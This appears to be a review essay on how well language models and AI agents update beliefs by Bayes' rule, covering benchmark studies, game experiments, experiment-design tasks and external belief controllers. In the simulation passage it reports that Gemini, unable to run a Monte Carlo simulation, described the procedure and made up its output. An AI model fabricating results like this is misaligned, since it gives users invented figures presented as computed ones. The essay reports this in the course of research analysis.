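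In the second setting, ProteinWorld, the model's answers can be checked against an external correct answer. The researchers invent protein classes, attributes and experiments, so that the model can't have read about them, and state every probability distribution in the prompt. Each world has eight classes and six experiments. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a new distribution over the classes. The researchers compare this distribution with the exact posterior. They also compare the probability the model gives to the correct class with the probability given by an exact Bayesian program that chooses its own experiments.

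A smaller example with four classes shows the calculation. An experiment reveals that one attribute equals −1.466. For a class called Xylocorein, this attribute has a Gaussian distribution with mean −0.784 and variance 0.430, so the density at the observed value is 0.354. For Nebulase, with mean 0.943 and variance 0.808, it is 0.012. The other two classes are practically ruled out. With equal priors, the posterior for Xylocorein is therefore

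$$\frac{0.354}{0.354 + 0.012} = 0.967.$$

Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B assigned Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the classes correctly but treated evidence of 29 to 1 as if it were less than 2 to 1. With reasoning on, it worked through the densities and gave Xylocorein 0.967.

In the full results, none of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately in either setting, and by the end all five gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the exact program did. The weaker models almost never identified the animal. Three of the five could also run with reasoning, and their posteriors in ProteinWorld were then nearly exact after any number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the exact program's performance there, and in twenty questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors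 in ProteinWorld occurred when the model made an arithmetic mistake or ran out of space before finishing. The models also wrote thousands of words rechecking answers that were already right, which would use a lot of computation in an agent that updates after every observation.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on each other nonlinearly. The likelihood is then an integral with no exact formula, and the natural method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random attribute values and averages the resulting likelihoods. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs after two experiments in one such world. The reference values also come from simulation, so they contain a little sampling error.

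| Protein class | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that the integral had no formula and correctly proposed a simulation. It could not run one, so it described the procedure and made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used average attribute values and gave two classes a probability of zero. This is a serious error because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could execute code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per class, and its probabilities came close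 to the reference. Across all runs in the harder worlds, it matched the exact program's performance.

Filbry and colleagues tested only this one model with code. Much stronger models already existed, and the researchers used three of them, including Claude Fable 5, to help edit the paper and its code. The results are therefore better read as a lower bound on what language models could calculate in late 2026.

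### Beliefs that go stale during a game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models update much worse in games with hidden information. Their main tests used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the first game, the model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent who is one of two types, each with its own fixed probabilities of playing A and B. The second is a three-player poker variant with 20 cards. The third is The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to find the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

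The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training linear probes, which are simple regressions that estimate the hidden fact from the network's internal activity just before it acts. The probes were usually more accurate than the model's own answers, so the network often contained information that was missing from those answers.

To check the updates, they used a measure from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which reports better coherence in larger and more capable models. If $b_t(1)$ and $b_t(2)$ are the beliefs in the two opponent types after round $t$, and $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ are the probabilities that each type would play the observed action, then Bayes' rule requires

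$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}.$$

Suppose a type 1 player chooses A 80% of the time and a type 2 player chooses it 40% of the time. Seeing A should double the odds that the player is type 1, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. A model that moves only to 60% has made 58% of the required change in log odds. Sobotka and colleagues measure the correlation, over many games, between the model's change in log odds and the change Bayes' rule requires. They also report the slope, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation.

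In the early rounds, the beliefs read by the probes moved roughly as they should. Their correlation with the Bayesian updates then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. For Llama in the two-action game, the slope started near one and then fell, so late evidence moved the belief too little. The stated beliefs began with a lower correlation and also got worse. Because both measures deteriorated, the probes are probably not the only cause.

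Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, report a related failure in two-player poker. Across 1,084 stated beliefs, Llama 3.1 70B's estimates were closer on average to a calculation based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's bets, though the difference was small (0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The model did not always act well on accurate beliefs. In the two-action game, choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34% of the distance between random choice and the best possible reply, partly because it favoured whichever action was labelled A. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, mostly closed the gap between belief and action with two options, but the gap returned with three. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*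 (2026) likewise finds that the probabilities models state do not perfectly match the beliefs implied by their decisions, although the discrepancies were small for the strongest models tested.

### Over-reaction to experimental data

In scientific work, the agent is not given a likelihood. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments on seven real datasets, for example to find the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments and then received the measured results. Some prompts used the full chemical names, some replaced them with generic labels, and a third, "blind" version presented the problem as an unexplained search over categories such as cars and birds.

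An agent can fail here in two opposite ways. It can cling to what it already believed, which the paper calls entrenchment, or it can over-react to each new result. To distinguish them, Akke and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning and estimate the probability that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. They then regressed the change in belief on the belief before it:

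$$b_{t+1} - b_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_t + \text{error}.$$

High beliefs tend to rise further when $\beta_1$ is positive, which indicates entrenchment, and to fall back when it is negative, as they would if the agent had over-reacted earlier. A second measure compares how far the agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. An agent that goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% has moved a long way but is as uncertain as when it started. This can happen to a Bayesian too, but on average a Bayesian's movement, measured in squared distance, equals the reduction in uncertainty.

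Errors in reading the beliefs can make a rational agent look as if it over-reacts. If an agent's belief stays at 50% and the judge once misreads it as 60%, the next correct reading looks like a retreat from a high belief. In 300 simulated campaigns by a perfectly Bayesian agent with noisy readings, the usual regression gave a slope of −0.035. Akke and colleagues removed this bias by using the belief from one step earlier, $b_{t-1}$, whose reading error is unrelated to the later ones:

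$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\ b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\ b_{t-1})}.$$

This brought the simulated agent's slope to 0.002. With similar corrections to both measures, the language models still over-reacted in every version of the prompt and at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose had a correlation of 0.76 with those the judge read from their reasoning. This analysis excludes one dataset because it was hard to assign beliefs to its ingredients.

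A badly calibrated prior could produce the same signs. If a model is 80% sure of ingredients that turn out to be best only half the time, exact updating will lower its high beliefs on average and make the slope negative. The large first movement fits this explanation. But the models also over-reacted in the blind version, where chemical knowledge could not mislead them, so priors are probably not the whole cause.

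The models chose experiments too cautiously. Although 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring, they mostly proposed experiments close to ones already in the prompt. Giving them a statistical tool that reported uncertainty helped only partly. When the researchers also removed the list of past results, leaving the tool as the only source of data, the models favored uncertain options about as strongly as Thompson sampling does. The study had too few datasets to show whether this improved the results. No setup clearly beat the average statistical method, though the models beat the best one on two datasets when they had the full chemical information.

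### Why the studies disagree

Written reasoning explains much of the difference between the protein results and the game results. Sobotka and colleagues asked the model for only a single letter and read its beliefs before it had written anything, so any updating had to happen in one pass through the network. Filbry's models also failed under similar conditions but were nearly exact once they could work through the calculation. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also finds that reasoning greatly improves inference from evidence but only modestly improves the choice of what to observe.

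The number of updates may matter less than what the model has to do at each one. The poker beliefs deteriorated by the third turn, whereas the reasoning models in ProteinWorld were still accurate after six experiments. In ProteinWorld, the prompt always contained the original prior and the complete list of results, so a reasoning model could recalculate the posterior from the beginning each time. Like a network that retrains on all its data, it didn't have to carry forward an approximate belief, so its errors could not compound. That advantage would shrink if a long task no longer fit in the context or if the agent kept only a summary of its history, though neither study tested this.

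Akke's models had no stated prior and no formula for how probable each measurement would be under each hypothesis, so they had no definite calculation to carry out. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the biochemistry results, because the models were reasoning when they formed those beliefs.

The models also erred in different directions, underreacting to evidence late in the games and overreacting to it in the experiments. Akke and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models that reasoned repeatedly without new data became entrenched in their first opinion. A general instruction to take evidence more seriously would therefore help in some settings and do harm in others.

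### When breaking Bayes' rule gives better answers

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a language model to take in evidence. They measured the information processing gap, which is the distance between the model's updated belief and the one that Bayes' rule requires. They calculated the required belief by eliciting the model's own prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses and multiplying them. Some approaches gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the actual task.

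Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' likelihoods are wrong, and a medical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient has a fever and chills, and a model rates each symptom as four times as likely with disease A as with disease B. If the two diseases were equally likely initially, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94% for A. But chills usually come with a fever, so the second symptom adds little evidence. If the true odds are 5 to 1, the right answer is 83%. A model that gives 80% when assessing the whole case violates Bayes' rule, judged by its own likelihoods, but is much closer to the right answer than the calculated 94%.

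This complicates the twenty-questions test, which also takes its likelihoods from the model. A gap between the model's belief and the reference shows that the two are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The exact program did win that game more often, so the likelihoods were evidently good enough. Yes-or-no facts about animals are easier to get right than the probability of a symptom or a laboratory result.

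### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Researchers can also train a model to update better, instead of relying on reasoning or code. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes how Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this. In their main task, an assistant recommended flights to a simulated user over several rounds and had to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. A program called the Bayesian Assistant kept a probability distribution over possible preferences, updated it after each choice, and reached 81% accuracy over 624 simulated users. The researchers then fine-tuned language models to give the same recommendations as this program, including its mistakes.

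Training the model to imitate the Bayesian program worked better than training it on the correct answers. A likely reason is that early in a conversation the correct answer depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. If the evidence favors a cheap flight and a short one equally, the model can only guess which is correct, and training on the correct answer rewards lucky guesses. The program's recommendation depends only on the evidence, so the model can learn to infer it from that evidence.

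The skill carried over from flights to hotel recommendations and web shopping, which the researchers had not trained the models to do. Hotels and products have different features from flights, but in all three tasks a user has fixed preferences and reveals them through choices, so the result doesn't show that the models would also update correctly about a tool that breaks halfway through a task. The trained model's belief is also still implicit, so a user sees the recommendation without the probabilities behind it.

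### Choosing the hypotheses and likelihoods

Most of these tests leave out the hard part of the problem, which is deciding what the hypotheses are and how probable each would make the evidence. ProteinWorld gives the model the list of hypotheses, the prior and every distribution, so the model only has to calculate the consequences. By late 2026, a reasoning model with code could do that very well, but a working agent has to make those decisions itself before it can calculate anything.

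In twenty questions, the model has to think of the possible animals itself. Under strict Bayesian updating, an animal missing from its first list would always have a probability of zero. Filbry and colleagues therefore let the model add new animals after every answer, which departs from Bayes' rule but is the only practical way to play. Similarly, if an agent investigating a software fault hasn't listed the true cause, exact updating will make it more and more confident in one of the wrong causes.

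The choice of likelihood can matter just as much. In the earlier example of a tool that breaks, the agent that assumed a fixed success rate was slow to detect the break even though its arithmetic was correct. Running the same calculation in a code interpreter would have given the same result. To detect the break sooner, the model has to include the possibility that tools break in its calculation, either before the failures start or soon after.

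## Does keeping an explicit belief outside the model make an agent more reliable?

Engineers can instead choose the hypotheses and likelihoods in advance and have a separate program, the controller, do the updating rather than the language model. The controller holds probabilities for a few variables that matter to the task and revises them by Bayes' rule. Language models, search tools and code runners only supply evidence. The controller picks the next action by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues argue for this design with examples but no experiments. Other groups have tested it, with mixed results.

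### One cycle of the controller

The main example is an assistant that writes a Python function from a description. One agent writes the code, another retrieves similar examples, a safety checker looks for risky code without running it, and a test runner executes the unit tests. The unknown $Y$ is 1 if the current draft would pass all its tests and 0 otherwise. Calling agent $i$ has a known cost.

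When an agent returns a message $z$, Bayes' rule needs the probability of that message for good drafts and for bad ones. It is hard to estimate the probability of a particular paragraph of text, so Papamarkou and colleagues turn the problem round. They would fit a model to past tasks that predicts from the message whether the draft passed, $q_i(y \mid z)$. Dividing this by the base rate $p_0(y)$ gives the likelihood up to a constant, and the belief $r$ changes as follows:

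$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\left[\frac{q_i(y \mid z)}{p_0(y)}\right]^{\alpha_i}.$$

With $\alpha_i = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. A smaller exponent gives the agent's evidence less weight.

Suppose 60% of first drafts pass, but only 30% of those with a certain safety warning do. If the checker issues that warning, the belief falls from 60% to 30% with an exponent of 1, and to 44% with an exponent of 0.5. Suppose also that working code is worth 10, broken code −20, and stopping without an answer 0. At 30%, returning the draft has an expected utility of $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 20 = -11$, so stopping is better. Running the tests first and returning the draft only if it passes is worth 3 on average, so the tests are worth running if doing so reduces utility by less than 3. At a belief of 95%, returning the draft at once is worth an expected 8.5 and testing first would raise that to 9.5, so the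 tests are worth running only if doing so reduces utility by less than 1.

Once the outcome is known, the controller can revise the exponents. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest making $\alpha_i$ proportional to $e^{-\beta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the sum of agent $i$'s logarithmic losses on past tasks and $\beta$ sets how quickly the exponent falls as losses grow. As written, this formula gives an agent that the controller calls frequently a smaller exponent than an equally good one that it rarely calls, because the first accumulates more loss. Using the average loss would avoid the problem.

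### Why put Bayes' rule in the controller?

Papamarkou and colleagues give several reasons not to make the model's weights Bayesian. The controller needs probabilities about the task, but a language model's word probabilities describe the next piece of text. The model may spread probability over several phrasings of a correct answer, or give every word a high probability when the task itself is uncertain. Neither prompted language models nor approximate Bayesian networks reliably update as Bayes' rule requires. A posterior over billions of weights also takes a great deal of computation, whereas a posterior over one yes-or-no variable takes almost none and can soon be checked for calibration against outcomes. Even with a perfectly Bayesian language model, someone would still have to decide how serious a mistake would be.

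The computational argument for keeping an explicit belief outside the model is convincing. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a controller for telecom support takes about 66 microseconds per step. It can call a language model when its own state does not determine what to send, for example when a customer departs from the script. Where data are scarce, the model's guess at a probability serves as a prior with the weight of a fixed number of past tasks, and real outcomes then correct it.

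However, a controller can't make weak evidence strong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) used agents' token probabilities and stated confidence to predict which customer-service tasks would fail. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, so the worst signals were no better than guessing. Fitting $q_i$ to past outcomes can correct a signal's overconfidence but can't add information, so after the correction most of these signals should hardly change the belief.

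### Tests where the controller knows the rules

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave GPT-4o the exact posterior as its only information about what had happened so far. They compared this agent with one that saw only the latest observation and one that kept a belief in plain language.

In the first task, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door more likely to be safe has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the agent should listen again. If the second reading agrees, the belief rises to 97% and the expected reward to 6.7. The second task is a simulated attack on a network of six nodes. Each node may or may not be vulnerable, so there are 64 possible hidden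 states. Each agent played each task 40 times.

| Result | Exact posterior | Belief in plain language | Latest observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: games won | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Tiger: mean return | 3.06 | −12.00 | −12.00 |
| Network: mean return | −2.80 | 7.87 | −5.40 |
| Network: nodes compromised | 2.53 | 2.45 | 1.95 |
| Network: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.908 | 0.779 | 0.880 |

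Both comparison agents opened a door after the first reading in every tiger game, while the agent with the posterior listened another 1.45 times on average. The extra listening is a sensible explanation for its advantage, but the evidence is thin. The 95% intervals for the returns overlap, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup as a reference for other tests, it won only 21 of 25 games, with a mean return of −9.23. The plain-language baseline may also have been weak. Its recorded belief stayed at 50–50, the value the researchers entered when they could not extract a probability from the text.

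On the network task, the returns don't show which method is better, though the plain-language agent had the highest average. The exact posterior had the worst Brier score. Given the same observations, no other belief can have a better expected Brier score than a correct posterior, so this result is probably due to chance or less informative observations. Using the posterior did make the agent more consistent than using the plain-language belief, meaning that its choices varied less between histories that imply the same probabilities. The paper's abstract reports better returns and calibration in both tasks, but these gains appear only in the tiger game. The abstract also lists six baselines, but the researchers ran only two of them.

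*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that could query a belief about where objects were in text-based household, science and grid-world tasks. In the household tasks, the belief starts by giving every possible location of an object the same probability. If there are five locations and the agent finds two of them empty, the probability of each of the other three rises from 20% to 33%. Access to the belief, combined with a check for invalid actions, helped in every comparison.

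Two controls show what the belief contributed. An agent that recorded everything it had seen but had no belief about unseen objects did worse than one with the belief. When objects were more likely to be in some places than others, an agent with only the list of possible places solved about as many tasks by the end as one that also had the probabilities, but it took more steps.

Kumar and colleagues built the beliefs by hand from the games' own rules, so part of the gain comes from extra knowledge. In one household task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, cupboards and drawers for an egg and ran out of steps. The egg was in the garbage can, which was on the belief's list of places. An agent in an unfamiliar building would have no such list.

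### Choosing questions by expected information

An agent can also use an explicit belief to choose its next question. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose candidate answers and possible questions, then selects the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the mutual information from the detection tests, with candidate answers in place of sampled weights. It equals the uncertainty about the reply minus the average uncertainty that would remain about it if the right candidate were known. In the paper's illustration, where the agent has to identify a famous person, "Is this person European?" scores $0.97 - 0.17 = 0.80$ bits, because it divides the candidates and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only $0.89 - 0.88 = 0.01$ bits, because the reply would be nearly as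 hard to predict if the agent already knew who the person was.

The belief is simpler than a Bayesian posterior. The program discards every candidate that conflicts with an earlier reply and gives the rest equal probability. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the target within 20 questions, with 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
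| Ask it to reason first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without checking candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Across six models and three categories, BED-LLM beat plain prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points and never did worse. These are large gains, although the models date from 2024. The last row shows a risk for any controller. When GPT-4o's candidates were not checked against earlier replies, choosing questions by expected information did worse than plain prompting on animals and things, because the questions separated candidates that those replies had already ruled out.

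### A forecasting test that Bayes' rule lost

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared explicit updating with a language model's own revisions. His agent searches the web for up to ten steps before forecasting an event. At each step, the model rewrites a short record containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, without using a formula to update the probability.

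For the explicit version, Murphy replayed the same search results and asked Gemini 3 Flash how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen, and if it were not, on a scale from 0 to 10. With $r_t(1)$ and $r_t(0)$ for the two ratings, the log odds of the event change by

$$\alpha \log\frac{r_t(1) + 0.5}{r_t(0) + 0.5}.$$

Ratings of 9 and 4 would move a belief from 50% to 68% with $\alpha = 1$, and to 56% with $\alpha = 0.35$.

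On 80 questions, the model's own revisions had a Brier score of about 0.088 (lower is better). The best of eight explicit versions scored 0.117, and ignoring the search results scored 0.136, so even the best explicit version achieved less than half the improvement of the model's own revisions. The explicit versions did worse even though Murphy chose each one's $\alpha$ on the same 80 questions, which favors them. The best values were between 0 and 0.35, so the ratings greatly overstated the evidence. For the version that conditioned on the full text of the earlier searches, the best value was 0, which discards the evidence.

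One forecast suggests why letting the model revise its belief freely can work better. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. In one run, the model raised its probability to 65% when it found that the US president had ordered the name change, and kept it there through several inconclusive searches. At the final step, with no new search result, it connected two signs that the site used fixed map images and lowered its probability to 28%. The site did not make the change. A controller that updates its belief only when an observation arrives would have stayed at 65%.

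The comparison is a fair test of asking a model for likelihoods. It is a weaker test of the controller that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, because that controller would learn its likelihoods from past outcomes, and nobody had done that for these questions.

Murphy also tested whether keeping the written record helps, using 400 forecasting questions. His main score, the Brier index, is 100 × (1 − √(Brier score)), so higher is better. The record added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, with an interval that only just included zero. Writing the belief down can therefore help without Bayes' rule, but not with every model.

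### Passing candidate answers between steps

When one agent hands its conclusion to another, the second may treat a guess as a fact. *LProp*, a method from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, passes on several candidate answers instead of one, each with a weight and a compressed piece of the model's internal activity. When new evidence arrives, the weight of candidate $i$ becomes

$$w_i \propto \big[(1-a)\,b_i + a\,p_i\big]\,e^{\rho_i},$$

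where $b_i$ is the inherited weight, $p_i$ is the probability based on the new evidence alone, $a$ sets the balance between them and $\rho_i$ is a learned adjustment. With $a = 0$, this has the form of Bayes' rule, but training chooses the factor $e^{\rho_i}$ to make the final answers accurate, and nothing makes it equal the probability of the evidence.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two small models on four sets of questions. It gave the most accurate answers in all eight combinations and was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gain varied a lot. With Mistral 7B on questions that require combining several documents, LProp scored 0.40 and the best alternative scored 0.29, but with Qwen3 8B on mathematics the scores were 0.895 and 0.892. LProp also used 61% fewer tokens than a method that reflects in text and 71% fewer than one that samples alternative decisions.

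Passing only the probabilities corrected fewer inherited errors than passing the internal content as well. A simple controller, which keeps only a list of probabilities, can therefore leave out information that a later step needs. However, LProp requires separate training for each model and access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used with models that users can reach only through text.

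### Counting the same evidence twice

A controller can do the arithmetic correctly and still be far too confident. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, and an agent reports evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The belief rises to $4/5 = 0.80$. Two more agents then return the same report. If the controller treats the three reports as independent, the odds become $4^3 = 64$ to 1 and the belief rises to 0.985. Ten such reports would bring the odds to about a million to one. But if all the agents run on the same model and read the same web page, the repeated reports add nothing, and the belief should stay at 0.80.

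Raising each likelihood to the power 1/3 fixes this case, because $(4^{1/3})^3 = 4$ and the belief returns to 0.80. Statisticians call this tempering, and the exponent $\alpha_i$ does it in the controller's update. But tempering also reduces the weight of independent evidence. If the three reports were independent, the correct belief would be 0.985, but the tempered controller would reach only 0.80.

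A more precise remedy is to model the dependence between reports. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing in a report if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and each later report copies the first one 80% of the time. After a first positive report, another has a probability of 0.96 if the hypothesis is true and 0.84 if it is false. Each later positive report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.14, and three positive reports give a belief of 0.84. Someone has to estimate from past tasks how often agents copy one another's mistakes, and the estimate will go out of date when an engineer changes a model or a search tool.

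### When the true hypothesis is missing

Papamarkou and colleagues give another example, in which agents investigate why a computer system failed. The listed causes are a memory leak, a race condition (a timing error), and a change in an outside service. Suppose the real cause is an expired security certificate. Each log entry the agents find is improbable under all three listed causes, with a probability of 0.02 for a memory leak and 0.01 for each of the other two. Bayes' rule compares only the listed causes, so it rates a memory leak as the most probable, even though a leak explains the entries poorly.

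The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". In the table, it starts at 5%, and the listed causes share the other 95% equally. Each log entry has a probability of 0.1 under the catch-all hypothesis.

| Log entries | Memory leak, no catch-all | Memory leak, with catch-all | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

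Without the catch-all, the controller has the same problem as the digit classifier that received a picture of a shoe. Its one advantage is that it can record how improbable the observations were under every hypothesis it considered. Chattopadhayay and Halder's engine raises a flag when an observation has zero probability in every state, but they describe this as a diagnostic, not a safeguard. The flag would miss the log entries above, which are unlikely but not impossible.

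No theory supplies the likelihood for a catch-all hypothesis. If each entry had been given a probability of 0.015 under the catch-all instead of 0.1, the catch-all would have fallen to 3% after five entries, leaving the memory leak at 91%. If an engineer sets this likelihood too high, the agent will mistake ordinary surprises for signs of an unknown cause. A catch-all also gives the agent no basis for choosing an action, beyond looking for new hypotheses or asking for help. LProp includes a catch-all for open-ended questions, and training determines how its weight changes.

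### What recalibration and abstention cost

Papamarkou and colleagues also recommend recalibrating evidence against past outcomes. Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence, but such claims have been right only 60% of the time on questions with a base rate of 50%. The correct likelihood ratio is 1.5 instead of 9, so a belief of 20% should rise to 27% instead of 69%. Recalibration needs many past cases with known outcomes. Unit tests give outcomes within seconds, but the cause of an outage may take days to confirm, and some research questions never get a definite answer. A correction learned on old tasks may also fail on new ones. Murphy found no clear gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts.

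Abstention means stopping or passing the decision to a person when the belief is not firm enough. It takes up the person's time and delays tasks that the agent would have got right. It also relies on the same probabilities whose errors it is meant to guard against. With a threshold of 95%, a controller that counts the same report three times will reach 98.5% and act without asking anyone. Recalculating the belief with different exponents can catch such cases. Here the result ranges from 80% to 98.5%, so the decision depends on an unchecked assumption, which is a good reason to ask a person.

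### The case against a separate belief

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that explicit beliefs become important in long, high-stakes tasks with many tools and correlated evidence. This is plausible but largely untested. The games and forecasts above lasted at most a few dozen steps, and none of the tests measured what happens when an agent's sources copy one another. Many engineers would say that good prompting is enough, since language models already plan, search and correct themselves. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities is what holds agents back. A controller also adds work and can introduce its own mistakes, as the forecasting test showed.

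The argument from reinforcement learning is harder to answer. A policy that sees the whole history has at least as much information as one that sees only a belief calculated from it. Training on reward can teach the policy whatever summary of the history is useful, and nobody has to write down a likelihood that may be wrong. This is probably the better method when many attempts are practical and the reward captures what people want. An explicit belief has an advantage when many attempts are impractical or when the losses change. In the code example, returning a draft without testing it is better than stopping once the belief that it works exceeds 67%. If the loss from broken code doubles to 40, the threshold rises to 80%, and the controller can apply it at once. A policy trained before the change would need more training, unless it had learned to take the size of this loss as an input.

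Strong models may also not need an explicit belief. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from the written record that helped two Gemini models. Sonnet 4.6 nearly solved the household and science tasks unaided, so access to a belief only made it slightly faster. Much stronger models than either existed by late 2026, and the reasoning models in the previous section calculate nearly exact posteriors when given the probabilities. But Sonnet still gained substantially in the grid world, where it had more room to improve. The benefit seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model, so a stronger model may still need help with harder tasks.

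Even if a model can calculate the posterior itself, a separate controller has other advantages. It can update thousands of times a second, and an operator can read its belief before it acts. It also applies the same stopping rule every time, whereas a model that keeps its own belief may change the hypotheses or the threshold halfway through a task. This flexibility can allow the model to add a cause that nobody had listed, but it makes its decisions harder to check.
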